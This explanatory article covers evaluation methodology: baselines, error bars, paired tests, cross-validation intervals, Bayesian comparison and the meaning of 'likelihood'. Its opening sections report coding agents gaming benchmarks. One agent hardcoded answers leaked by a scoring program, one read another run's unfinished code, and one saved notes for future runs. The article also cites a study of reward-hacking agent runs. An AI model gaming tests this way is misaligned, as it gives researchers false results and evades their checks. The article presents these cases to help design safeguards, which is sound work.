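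A model with a large gap between its visible and hidden error is not always worse than one with a small gap. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two agents write programs that identify Quran verses in noisy transcripts. In two of its three runs with a hidden test set, OpenAI's Codex reached an error of about 0.008 on the visible recordings but 0.08 to 0.09 on the hidden ones. Anthropic's Claude Code had smaller gaps, but its hidden errors were 0.08 to 0.15. Codex's visible error greatly understated its hidden error, but its programs in those two runs were at least as good as most of Claude Code's.

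### Rules for agent-run experiments

Since instructions had little effect in BAITBENCH, the safeguards should be part of the setup:

1. Before the agent starts, set aside two validation sets and a test set, and store their labels where the agent cannot reach them.
2. Start each run in a fresh environment that contains only what the agent needs.
3. Have a separate program score a fixed number of submissions on the first validation set.
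4. Choose the final model on the second validation set, and score it once on the test set.
5. Automatically save the code, output and score of every run, including failures.

Agents can get labels indirectly. In an earlier experiment by Askarbekuly and colleagues, the scoring program printed the correct answer whenever the agent's program made a mistake. Codex wrote 19 to 41 verse numbers into each of its final programs, many of them answers to particular recordings. Codex stopped doing this after the team hid the answers, added a hidden test set, told the agents about it and isolated the runs. During these changes, one agent read another's unfinished solution through a shared code history, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs. If a benchmark's answers are public, the environment also needs to block web access, as the FinQA case shows.

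Limiting both the number of submissions and the detail of the replies gives a usable guarantee. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, some agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best, a stricter version of the Ladder. They had 50 submissions, and the run ended after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation examples, the formula for models fixed in advance then gives a margin of 4.7 points, after dividing δ among the seven improvements. With full scores, the corresponding margin for the fiftieth submission would be about 20 points. On all eight data sets, the restricted agents did as well as those that received full scores, or slightly better.

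Saved runs let an auditor count the attempts and find the step that went wrong, but a summary of the log is not enough. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined 169 agent runs that contained reward hacking. The median run had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the hack. The record should also show where each input variable came from. *LeakBench* (2026), an audit program for agents that build clinical prediction models, fails a model if this information is missing.

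Researchers can also check a result by having a fresh agent reproduce it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 128 tokens, but no validation data or code. The agent failed to match the validation score at each of the 38 checkpoints with large gaps, but at only 6 of the other 64. A description that short can hold a general method but not many memorized answers. The check would not expose a shortcut that is also in the training data, such as entity overlap, because the fresh agent could use it too.

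## Comparing two systems: baselines, metrics and error bars

Even an accurate test score describes only one system. Most papers claim more, namely that a new method beats a baseline, the existing or simpler method they compare it with. To support such a claim, the researcher has to do four things:

1. Train and test both systems on the same data.
2. Tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method.
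3. Choose the metric before seeing the results.
4. Estimate how much the difference could vary by chance.

### Tuning the baseline

Research on LoRA shows what happens when the second step is missing. LoRA is an efficient way to train an existing language model for a new task. It leaves each large matrix W of the original model fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin matrices have a width (or rank) of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Researchers have since published dozens of variants, often reporting large gains. One variant, PiSSA, takes the starting values of A and B from the largest components of W.

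In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 used a single fixed learning rate. They then compared nine variants with plain LoRA, trying learning rates over three orders of magnitude. On mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the ten methods' best scores were within 0.84 percentage points of each other.

The table shows part of their results for another model, Gemma-3-1B, as percentages of mathematics problems solved.

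| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Best for each method | 20.5 | 20.7 |

A paper would report a three-point gain for PiSSA if it fixed the learning rate at 0.0002, but a four-point loss at 0.0011. With each method at its best, the gap is 0.2 points, well below the standard deviation of about 0.8 across repeated runs.

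Comparing LoRA and PiSSA with the same settings is unfair because they can need different learning rates. In theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature of the loss. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA starts with about ten times LoRA's curvature, and its best learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's.

They seem to have picked each method's best learning rate by its test score, which makes all the peaks somewhat too high. Fregonara and colleagues consider such comparisons reasonable if every method is tuned on the test set and the paper says so. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found the same pattern. At a very low learning rate, one variant beat plain LoRA by 11 points on GSM8K, but plain LoRA had a higher peak than most variants.

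These results do not rule out a useful variant. Lee and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and left some settings untuned. They also cite LoRA-One, a variant they did not test, whose creators reported a gain of about 2 percent after searching learning rates thoroughly.

In other cases, tuning the baseline shrinks a gain without removing it. Optimizers are the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, and several papers had claimed that new ones trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double the training speed of a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models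 with 1.2 billion parameters.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists failure to identify the source of a gain as one of four bad habits in the field. Its main example is a study by Melis and colleagues of the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997 for processing sequences such as text. A series of papers had credited their progress to new network designs, but the gains came from better tuning, and a well-tuned standard LSTM beat the newer designs. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that reviewers' taste for technical novelty encouraged authors to present complicated models. They recommended ablation studies, which remove one change at a time to see which matter, but said that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

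An ablation would not reveal an undertuned baseline, because it compares versions of the new method with each other. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites two reviews that checked the baselines. One tried to replicate seven papers on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, and found that the papers had greatly understated the original models' scores. The other examined 76 papers that claimed to solve differential equations faster with machine learning than with numerical methods, and found understated baselines in 60.

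The choice of baseline can matter as much as its tuning. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of agents that speed up software, one program ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive starting code but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable baseline.

Researchers should give each method the same search budget and report the ranges they searched. If a method's best learning rate lies at the edge of its range, they should extend the range, because a better value may lie outside it.

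### Choosing the metric

Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 data sets, using six common metrics, including accuracy, AUC, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases detected). On 31 percent of the data sets, the winner depended on the metric.

Some of these reversals are to be expected. A model that raises more alarms usually gains recall and loses precision, so each of two similar models can easily win on one of those metrics. Some reversals may also be near-ties, since Roth found that a new random seed alone changed the winner about 10 percent of the time. The figure could be quite different for other algorithms or metrics. Still, a researcher who calculates all six metrics and reports the most flattering one can often make either method look better.

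The metric should fit the system's intended use. A screening test that must not miss a disease needs high recall, perhaps with a limit on false alarms. Naming one main metric before the experiment prevents researchers from choosing it after they see the results, and the paper can still report other metrics.

### What each error bar covers

If a researcher repeated an experiment, the score could change for several reasons:

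- **Test questions:** another sample of questions might be easier or harder.
- **Sampled answers:** a language model can answer the same question differently each time.
- **Random seeds:** training again with a new seed gives a slightly different model.
- **Data splits:** another division of the data gives different training and test sets.

Papers often print "±" without saying which of these they measured.

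| Error bar | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error over questions, one answer each | Questions and sampled answers | Seeds and splits |
| Spread of repeated runs of one model on the same questions | Sampled answers | Questions, seeds and splits |
| Spread over training seeds on one test set | Seeds and sampled answers | Questions and splits |
| Spread over cross-validation folds | Some of each source that changes between folds | The variation that folds share |

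Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes Terminal-Bench, which tests programming agents on fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on repeated runs alone. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Its score never varies between runs, but it could easily get 45 or 55 right on another 100 questions of the same kind.

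More answers per question reduce only the second source of variation. If σ²_q is the variance in difficulty between questions and σ²_a is the average variance between answers to the same question, the standard error with n questions and K answers to each is

√((σ²_q + σ²_a/K)/n).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions, σ²_q, is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question, σ²_a, is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. The researcher must first average the K answers to each question and treat that average as one observation, because answers to the same question are not independent observations.

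Related questions cause the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the similarity between questions on the same passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, so the correct errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

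### A paired comparison

Suppose an old system answers 70 percent of 500 questions correctly and a new one answers 73 percent of the same questions correctly.

| | New system right | New system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 330 | 20 |
| Old system wrong | 35 | 115 |

The simplest calculation treats the scores as independent. Their standard errors are √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 2.05 points and √(0.73 × 0.27/500) = 1.99 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 1.99²) = 2.85 points, so the three-point gap is 1.05 standard errors. Two equally good systems would show a gap at least this large about 29 percent of the time.

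A paired comparison uses the difference between the two systems' scores on each question. The difference is +1 on the 35 questions only the new system got right, −1 on the 20 only the old one got right, and 0 on the other 445. The mean difference is 15/500, or 3 points, as before. The variance of the differences is 55/500 − 0.03² = 0.109, so the standard error is √(0.109/500) = 1.48 points and the gap is 2.03 standard errors.

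The first calculation would be right if each system had answered its own random set of 500 questions. The new system might then have scored higher because its questions were easier. Here both systems faced the same questions, so an easy set raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is large when two systems succeed on the same questions. In this example, their results have a correlation of 0.73.

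All the evidence about which system is better comes from the 55 questions on which they disagree. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 35 to 20 is a fairly unusual result for 55 tosses. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers, uses these two counts:

(|35 − 20| − 1)²/(35 + 20) = 3.56.

This gives a p-value of 0.059. Without the −1, which corrects for counts being whole numbers, it would be 0.043. The evidence is therefore borderline, though much stronger than it appeared in the first calculation.

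Pairing helps less when systems succeed on different questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models that scored between 24 and 29 percent on 1,497 hard questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a typical difference only from about 1.6 points to 1.3. Five of the 15 comparisons between models were significant with or without pairing.

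A paired comparison requires both models' results on each question, which many papers do not publish. Wang compared many pairs of language models and suggests a rule of thumb that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In the example, this would be 2.05 points, so the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors.

The paired calculation accounts for variation from the questions and sampled answers but not from the training seeds. It can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that the method behind it is better. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, significant differences appeared more often than expected by chance, so some seeds had produced better models. To claim that a training method is better, researchers need to train several models with each method.

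### Cross-validation intervals

When data are scarce, researchers often run five-fold cross-validation, divide the standard deviation of the five scores by √5, and report the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the result as a 95 percent interval. Roth tested this by setting aside half of each data set, cross-validating on the other half, and checking whether the interval contained the score on the held-out half. Averaged over three algorithms, the interval contained that score only 55 percent of the time. The figure was nearly the same for small and large data sets.

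One reason is that dividing by √5 assumes five independent scores. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples. If those shared examples are unusually helpful, several models do well together, and the spread between the folds does not measure this shared effect.

Suppose each fold score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ. With k folds, the true variance of their mean is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, but the usual formula gives σ²(1 − ρ)/k on average. With k = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the true standard error is √(1.8/0.8) = 1.5 times the reported one.

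Nadeau and Bengio's 2003 correction makes the same adjustment by replacing the factor 1/k in the variance with 1/k plus the ratio of test to training examples. For five folds, the new factor is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, which also widens the interval by a factor of 1.5. The correction is approximate because no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every kind of data, as Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004.

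A second reason is that five scores give only a rough estimate of their own spread. The t distribution allows for this with a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96. Roth compared several remedies on two algorithms, with three rounds of cross-validation per data set.

| Method | Coverage, logistic regression | Coverage, decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 61% | 57% |
| t multiplier | 75% | 72% |
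| Nadeau-Bengio correction | 76% | 76% |
| Standard deviation not divided by √5 | 87% | 87% |

Roth recommends the last method, which is deliberately wide. However, all these figures probably understate how often the intervals contain the true value, because the score on the held-out half also has chance error. If that error is about as large as the cross-validation error and independent of it, even a perfect 95 percent interval would contain the held-out score only about 83 percent of the time. The last method may therefore be wider than necessary. Roth also cites simulations by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani in which intervals missed two to three times as often as they should, which would be 10 to 15 percent of the time for a 95 percent interval. The usual interval is too narrow, but the 55 percent figure exaggerates by how much.

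To compare two methods by cross-validation, researchers should use the same folds for both, calculate the difference on each fold and apply the correction to those differences.

### P-values and multiple comparisons

A p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least as large as the one found if the two systems were equally good. For the 500 questions, it is about 0.04 or 0.06, depending on the version of the test. The p-value is not the probability that the systems are equally good, which also depends on a prior probability.

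*A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) repeats two further warnings from the American Statistical Association. A p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and no conclusion should rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. With 50,000 questions and the same rate of disagreement, a gap of 0.3 points would have about the same p-value as the three-point gap with 500. A large p-value does not show that two systems are equal, since the test set may have been too small to detect a real difference.

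Testing more pairs of models makes a false alarm more likely. Four models form six pairs. If all four are equally good and each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, six independent tests would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁶). In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the chance was 19 percent, because tests that share a model tend to produce false alarms together.

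The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with six tests each p-value must be at most 0.05/6 = 0.0083. In the simulation, this lowered the false-alarm rate to 4 percent. Holm's method also guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent, and it can detect more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

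Of the five significant pairs among the six real models, three remained significant under either correction. One of those three narrowly missed the threshold of 0.0033 under another reasonable statistical model, with a p-value of 0.0034.

Testing only whether a new method beats each of five baselines takes five tests instead of 15, which allows a less strict threshold. The count should include comparisons the paper leaves out, such as those on other metrics or benchmarks where the method did not win.

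### Bayesian comparison

Williams recommends replacing significance tests with a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior distribution for the difference between the systems and updates it with the test results. The researcher chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, such as one percentage point of accuracy either way. The analysis then gives the probabilities that the new system is practically better, practically equivalent or practically worse. If none of these probabilities reaches, say, 95 percent, the comparison is undecided.

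For the 500 questions, let φ be the share of disagreements that the new system wins. If every value of φ is equally likely beforehand, 35 wins and 20 losses give a Beta(36, 21) distribution, with a mean of 0.63. Williams's default region runs from about 0.45 to 0.55, which here is a difference of about one point of accuracy in either direction. The probability is about 90 percent that the new system is practically better and about 10 percent that the two systems are practically equivalent, so the result is undecided. These probabilities are usually closer to what a researcher wants to know than "p = 0.043" is.

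The conclusion can depend heavily on the region. In one of Williams's examples, two systems had to recognize natural mixtures of Danish and English in 1,000 pairs of sentences. The first system alone was right on 198 pairs and the second alone on 159. McNemar's test gave p = 0.045, but the Bayesian analysis gave only a 57 percent probability that the first system was practically better. With so many disagreements, the default region covers differences of up to 3.6 points, almost as large as the observed difference of 3.9 points. With a region of one point either way, the probability would be about 94 percent.

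A defender of the older methods can reply that most of the benefit comes from the region of practical equivalence, which does not require a prior. The paired 95 percent confidence interval for the 500 questions runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points. It overlaps the region from −1 to 1, so this method also leaves the comparison undecided. The two methods agree because, with a flat prior, the Bayesian calculation for an average difference uses the same t distribution as an ordinary confidence interval. An informative prior could add information, such as how rarely new methods bring large gains, but researchers may disagree about what that prior should be.

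Williams also argues, citing Gelman and colleagues, that Bayesian analysis makes multiple comparisons less of a problem, because two systems are almost never exactly equal. But if a researcher analyzes 20 systems separately with flat priors and reports the best, its estimated lead is still too high on average. A hierarchical model can correct this by estimating all the systems together and pulling extreme results toward the average. Williams sees merit in doing this across algorithms but leaves it to future work. With either approach, researchers need to fix the region and the list of comparisons before seeing the results.

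## Probability and likelihood: what each word means

A Bayesian comparison combines a prior with test results through a function that statisticians call the likelihood. "Likelihood" and "probability" are synonyms in everyday English, and many machine learning papers use them that way, but in statistics they are different quantities. A reader who confuses them can draw a false conclusion from correct numbers.

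### Two ways to read one formula

Let y stand for data and θ for a model's parameters. The formula p(y | θ) gives the probability of y when the parameters equal θ. (For continuous data it gives a density, which is probability per unit.)

The data model is the formula p(y | θ) as a function of the data y, with the parameter θ fixed. It gives a probability to every data set that could occur, and these probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood is the same formula as a function of θ, with y fixed at the observed data. We use it to compare values of θ by how probable each one makes those data.

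Both functions share one formula, so it helps to give them separate names. Bob Carpenter, a designer of the statistical programming language Stan, names them separately in a comment on Aki Vehtari's *A data model is not just a "likelihood"* (2026). The likelihood is L(θ) = p(y_obs | θ), where y_obs is the observed data. The data-generating distribution is p(y | θ_true), where θ_true is one particular value of the parameter.

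Suppose someone flips a coin ten times, and θ is its probability of landing heads. The probability of 7 heads is

120·θ⁷(1 − θ)³,

because 7 heads and 3 tails can come in 120 different orders. This table gives the probabilities of three groups of results for four values of θ.

| θ | 6 heads or fewer | 7 heads | 8 heads or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.989 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
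| 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.267 | 0.383 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.057 | 0.930 |

The probabilities in each row come from a data model and add up to 1. The column for 7 heads shows four points on the likelihood function, which need not add up to any particular number.

A result of 7 heads is about 2.3 times as probable with θ = 0.7 as with a fair coin (0.267/0.117). This number is the likelihood ratio, and here it is weak evidence of a biased coin. In *Bayes for Beginners*, an introduction for psychologists, Gallistel uses the same numbers for the example of a person who correctly predicts 7 of 10 coin tosses, and stresses that only ratios of likelihoods have meaning. The size of a single likelihood depends on how we describe the data. If we recorded the exact order of the flips, both likelihoods would lose the factor of 120, but their ratio would still be 2.3.

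Maximum likelihood estimation estimates θ as the value with the highest likelihood. Here the log-likelihood is 7·ln θ + 3·ln(1 − θ) plus a constant. Its slope, 7/θ − 3/(1 − θ), is zero at θ = 0.7, which is the observed share of heads.

### From a likelihood to a probability for θ

The area under the likelihood function between θ = 0 and θ = 1 is

∫ 120·θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 120 × 7!·3!/11! = 1/11.

The area under a probability distribution for θ would be 1. Multiplying the likelihood by 11 would give it that area, but this amounts to assuming that every value of θ was equally probable before the first flip.

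That assumption is a prior, a probability distribution for θ that does not depend on the new data. Bayes's rule combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution for θ given the data:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) × p(θ).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With the uniform prior, 7 heads in 10 flips give an 89 percent posterior probability that θ is above 0.5.

A different prior can reverse the conclusion, even though the likelihood ratio stays the same. Suppose the coin comes from a bag with 1,000 fair coins for every coin with θ = 0.7. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the odds are 1,000 to 2.3 that the coin is fair, so the probability that it is biased is about 0.2 percent.

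### Fisher's new word

The technical meaning of "likelihood" comes from the British statistician Ronald Fisher. In 1912, Fisher proposed choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, and called them the most probable values. He warned in the same paper that what he called "relative probability" could be used to compare one value with another, but not to give the probability of a range of values. *R. A. Fisher and the Making of Maximum Likelihood 1912–1922* (Aldrich, 1997) traces how his reasoning changed over the next decade.

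The old wording led Karl Pearson, then a leading figure in British statistics, and several collaborators to misread Fisher's work on correlation in 1917 as resting on Bayes's theorem. In *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?*, Edwards (1997) says this misreading prompted Fisher to give "likelihood" its technical definition in *On the "Probable Error" of a Coefficient of Correlation* (1921).

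*On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) introduced the name "maximum likelihood" and explained why a sample alone cannot give a probability distribution for θ. Fisher defined probability as a frequency in a population, and a sample does not show how often each value of θ occurs among coins. Assuming a uniform prior does not solve this problem, because whether a prior is uniform depends on the scale used for θ.

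Suppose a researcher knows nothing about θ and therefore treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally probable. The probability that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is then 20 percent. But the researcher could instead describe the coin by an angle φ, where sin φ = 2θ − 1, and treat all values of φ as equally probable. The probability of the same range of coins is then only about 13 percent, so the same ignorance leads to two different answers.

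Changing the scale does not change the likelihood of any coin. A coin with θ = 0.7 still gives 7 heads with probability 0.267, and it still has the highest likelihood. The area under the curve does change, from 0.091 to 0.206, so although we can calculate it, we learn nothing about the coin from it. Fisher therefore wrote that likelihood "is incapable of being integrated".

A Bayesian can accept all this and reply that a prior is an assumption, which the researcher should state and vary. Fisher's two priors would give almost the same posterior after 7,000 heads in 10,000 flips, but the choice matters more with 10 flips. Where real frequencies exist, as with the bag of coins, the prior is not arbitrary.

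Some statisticians have criticized Fisher's choice of the word "likelihood". Edwards quotes C. A. B. Smith's remark that it was "a little unfortunate", since "likelihood" and "probability" mean virtually the same thing in ordinary language. Edwards suggests that a word related to "support" might have been better.

### The chance that a flagged item is contaminated

People confuse these terms in three main ways. They call the data model, or any probability, a likelihood. They assume that the data model can be recovered from the likelihood. They also read a likelihood as the probability that a hypothesis is true, and this mistake can cause the largest errors.

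Suppose a program checks benchmark questions for contamination. It flags 90 percent of the contaminated questions and 5 percent of the clean ones, and 2 percent of all questions are contaminated. The expected counts for 10,000 questions are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 180 | 20 |
| Clean | 490 | 9,310 |

A flag is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as probable for a contaminated question as for a clean one. But only 180 of the 670 flagged questions are contaminated, so the probability that a flagged question is contaminated is 27 percent. Someone who mistook the 90 percent likelihood for this probability would overstate it by a factor of more than three.

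The calculation is simplest with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Before the check, the odds of contamination are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies them by 18, giving odds of 18 to 49, or a probability of 27 percent. If half of all questions were contaminated, the probability after a flag would be 95 percent. If only one in a thousand were, it would be less than 2 percent.

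The flag is still useful, since it raises the probability of contamination from 2 to 27 percent. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the question, the probability would rise to 87 percent, provided the two detectors make their errors independently. If both react to the same harmless phrase, the second flag raises the probability much less.

The same mistake is harder to spot when nobody mentions a prior. Gallistel wrote that, after 7 successes in 10 tries, the true success rate is "very unlikely to be 0.1". A commenter objected that the likelihood function shows only that a success rate of 0.1 would rarely produce 7 successes. If someone had built the experiment to have a rate of 0.1, a surprising result would not change that rate. Gallistel replied that the sentence was about relative likelihoods.

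Seven successes are about 30,000 times as probable with a rate of 0.7 as with 0.1, so Gallistel's conclusion is safe for most purposes. But if the prior odds were a million to one in favor of 0.1 over 0.7, the odds after the experiment would still favor 0.1 by about 33 to 1. The commenter was right about the logic, although a large likelihood ratio often makes the error harmless in practice.

### Different data models with the same likelihood

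The likelihood function alone does not determine the data model. Vehtari's example uses the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events in a fixed time, and the gamma distribution, which describes the waiting time until a fixed number of events.

Suppose a program crashes at an unknown average rate of λ times an hour. One researcher runs it for 10 hours and counts 3 crashes. The Poisson formula gives this result a probability of

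(10λ)³·e^(−10λ)/3!.

Another researcher runs the program until the third crash, which happens after exactly 10 hours. The gamma formula gives this result a density of

λ³·10²·e^(−10λ)/2!.

As functions of λ, both are constant multiples of λ³·e^(−10λ), so both are highest at 0.3 crashes an hour. The constants cancel in likelihood ratios. Measuring time in minutes would divide the gamma density by 60 for every value of λ, so the ratios would stay the same. *Likelihood, and Maximum Likelihood, in Statistics* (Shalizi, 2026) gives the general version of this result.

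The data models still differ. If the first researcher repeated the experiment, every run would last 10 hours and the number of crashes would vary. The second researcher's runs would all have three crashes but would vary in length. Someone who knew only the function λ³·e^(−10λ) could not tell which kind of data to simulate.

Vehtari wants to keep the terms apart partly because of simulation. Before collecting data, a Bayesian can draw parameter values from the prior and use the data model to generate artificial data from them. If the artificial data look absurd, something is wrong with the prior or the data model. A likelihood cannot replace the data model in this check because there are no observed data yet.

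### Stopping after ten flips or after the third tail

Two data models can share a likelihood but give different p-values. For example, suppose one researcher plans to flip a coin ten times, another plans to flip until the third tail, and both get 7 heads and 3 tails.

For the researcher with ten fixed flips, the likelihood is 120·θ⁷(1 − θ)³. For the other researcher, the tenth flip must be a tail, and the other two tails can fall anywhere in the first nine flips. This can happen in 36 ways, so the likelihood is 36·θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The two functions are proportional, so in both cases the likelihood at θ = 0.7 is 2.3 times the likelihood at θ = 0.5.

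A one-sided p-value counts only results that favor heads. For ten fixed flips, it is the probability that a fair coin gives 7 or more heads:

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.172.

For the researcher who waits for the third tail, it is the probability of getting at least 7 heads first. This happens whenever the first nine flips include at most two tails:

(1 + 9 + 36)/512 = 0.090.

The observed flips could be identical, even in order. The p-values differ because they include the probabilities of results that did not occur, and the two plans allow different results. For instance, only the second plan could have produced 20 heads and 3 tails.

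The same issue arises when comparing two AI systems, where "heads" is a question that only the new system answers correctly and "tails" is one that only the old system does. A researcher may plan to test 1,000 questions but stop after 400 because the lead already looks convincing. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the number of questions did not depend on the results. If the researcher checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first two-sided p-value below 0.05, two equally good systems will produce a false alarm about 14 percent of the time. With ten checks, the rate is about 19 percent.

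### The dispute over the likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, given a data model, the likelihood function contains all the evidence the data provide about θ, and proportional likelihood functions express the same evidence. If this is right, the two coin researchers should draw the same conclusion about θ.

Bayesians usually accept the likelihood principle, since proportional likelihoods with the same prior give the same posterior. So do likelihoodists such as Edwards, who judge evidence directly by likelihood ratios. A well-known story by the statistician John Pratt supports their view. An engineer measures the voltages of some tubes and gets readings between 75 and 99. A statistician then learns that the meter stops at 100 and insists on a new analysis. The engineer finds it absurd that a limit with no effect on the readings should change the conclusions drawn from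 them.

Supporters can also point to a guarantee that holds under any stopping rule. Suppose a researcher flips a fair coin and will stop as soon as the flips are at least 20 times as probable under θ = 0.7 as under θ = 0.5. Every sequence that ends the experiment is at least 20 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1 with the biased coin, so they add up to at most 1/20 with the fair coin. The researcher can therefore check after every flip and still have at most a 5 percent chance of finding evidence this strong for the wrong value of θ.

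The guarantee requires an alternative chosen in advance. If the researcher instead compares θ = 0.5 with whichever value fits best so far, the ratio will eventually pass 20 even for a fair coin. Averaging the likelihood over a prior fixed in advance restores the guarantee.

Those who reject the principle are mostly frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would mislead researchers over many repetitions. They consider the stopping rule part of the evidence because it affects that error rate. They would have the researcher fix the number of questions in advance or correct for the repeated checks, for example by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five checks. They can also reply that the guarantee about stopping at a ratio of 20 is itself an error-rate calculation, which suggests that error rates matter.

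Mathematical proofs have not settled the dispute. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two assumptions that many statisticians found reasonable. One is that a summary containing all the information about θ is as good as the full data. The other is that if chance decides which of two experiments to run, only the one that was run matters. Birnbaum later abandoned the principle. Michael Evans and Deborah Mayo have disputed the proof, and Greg Gandenberger has offered a new one. CERN's *What is the likelihood function*, an article for particle physicists, describes the issue as unresolved.

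Some Bayesian methods also break the principle. CERN's article discusses "objective" priors, which researchers derive from the data model by a formal rule instead of from their beliefs. These priors can depend on the experiment's design. Under Harold Jeffreys's rule, a common one, the same 7 heads and 3 tails give an average θ of 0.68 after ten fixed flips and 0.71 after flipping until the third tail.

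In large samples, the approaches usually give similar estimates of a quantity such as a particle's mass, but they can still disagree strongly about whether an effect exists. A paper that reports an evaluation that stopped early should therefore state the stopping rule and how often the researchers checked the results. A frequentist needs this information to calculate an error rate, and other readers can ignore it.

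Even those who accept the likelihood principle cannot use it to justify leaving out results, because it applies to the likelihood of all the data. If a researcher runs five evaluations and reports only the best, the likelihood of the reported result omits the evidence from the other four.

### Complaints about machine learning's usage

Vehtari complains that people increasingly call the data model a likelihood. A student once asked Vehtari how a discrete binomial model and a continuous prior could give a continuous posterior. The data model is a function of the number of heads, which is discrete, but the posterior uses the likelihood, which is a continuous function of θ. Calling both functions "the likelihood" hides this difference, which is the answer to the student's question.

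Vehtari concedes that context makes the meaning clear in easy cases, but argues that the habit causes trouble in harder ones. Sometimes a researcher knows only that certain measurements exceed a limit, as when a benchmark stops every task after an hour. The unknown finishing times are data that the model could have generated, but the researcher has to estimate them, like parameters. Nobody knows beforehand which tasks will run out of time, so the line between data and parameters depends on the results. In a model like this, a reader cannot easily guess what "the likelihood" includes.

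Carpenter (2026), in *In ML, everyone's Humpty Dumpty*, reports that machine learning researchers use "likelihood" for the distribution that generates the data, and sometimes for any density. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's character, who makes words mean whatever he chooses. Carpenter considers these uses deliberate because the researchers stand by their definitions. People also use "prior" for any base rate they put into Bayes's rule, such as the 2 percent in the contamination example. Carpenter would reserve the word for a distribution over parameters.

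One defense is that every field may define its own terms. Fisher did so when he gave the ordinary English word "likelihood" a narrow meaning, and a commenter on Gallistel's article points out that most speakers still treat it as a synonym for "probability". In the discussion of Vehtari's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman warns against picking one "true" definition of a concept used in many areas. He was discussing names for the data model, but the point also applies to "likelihood".

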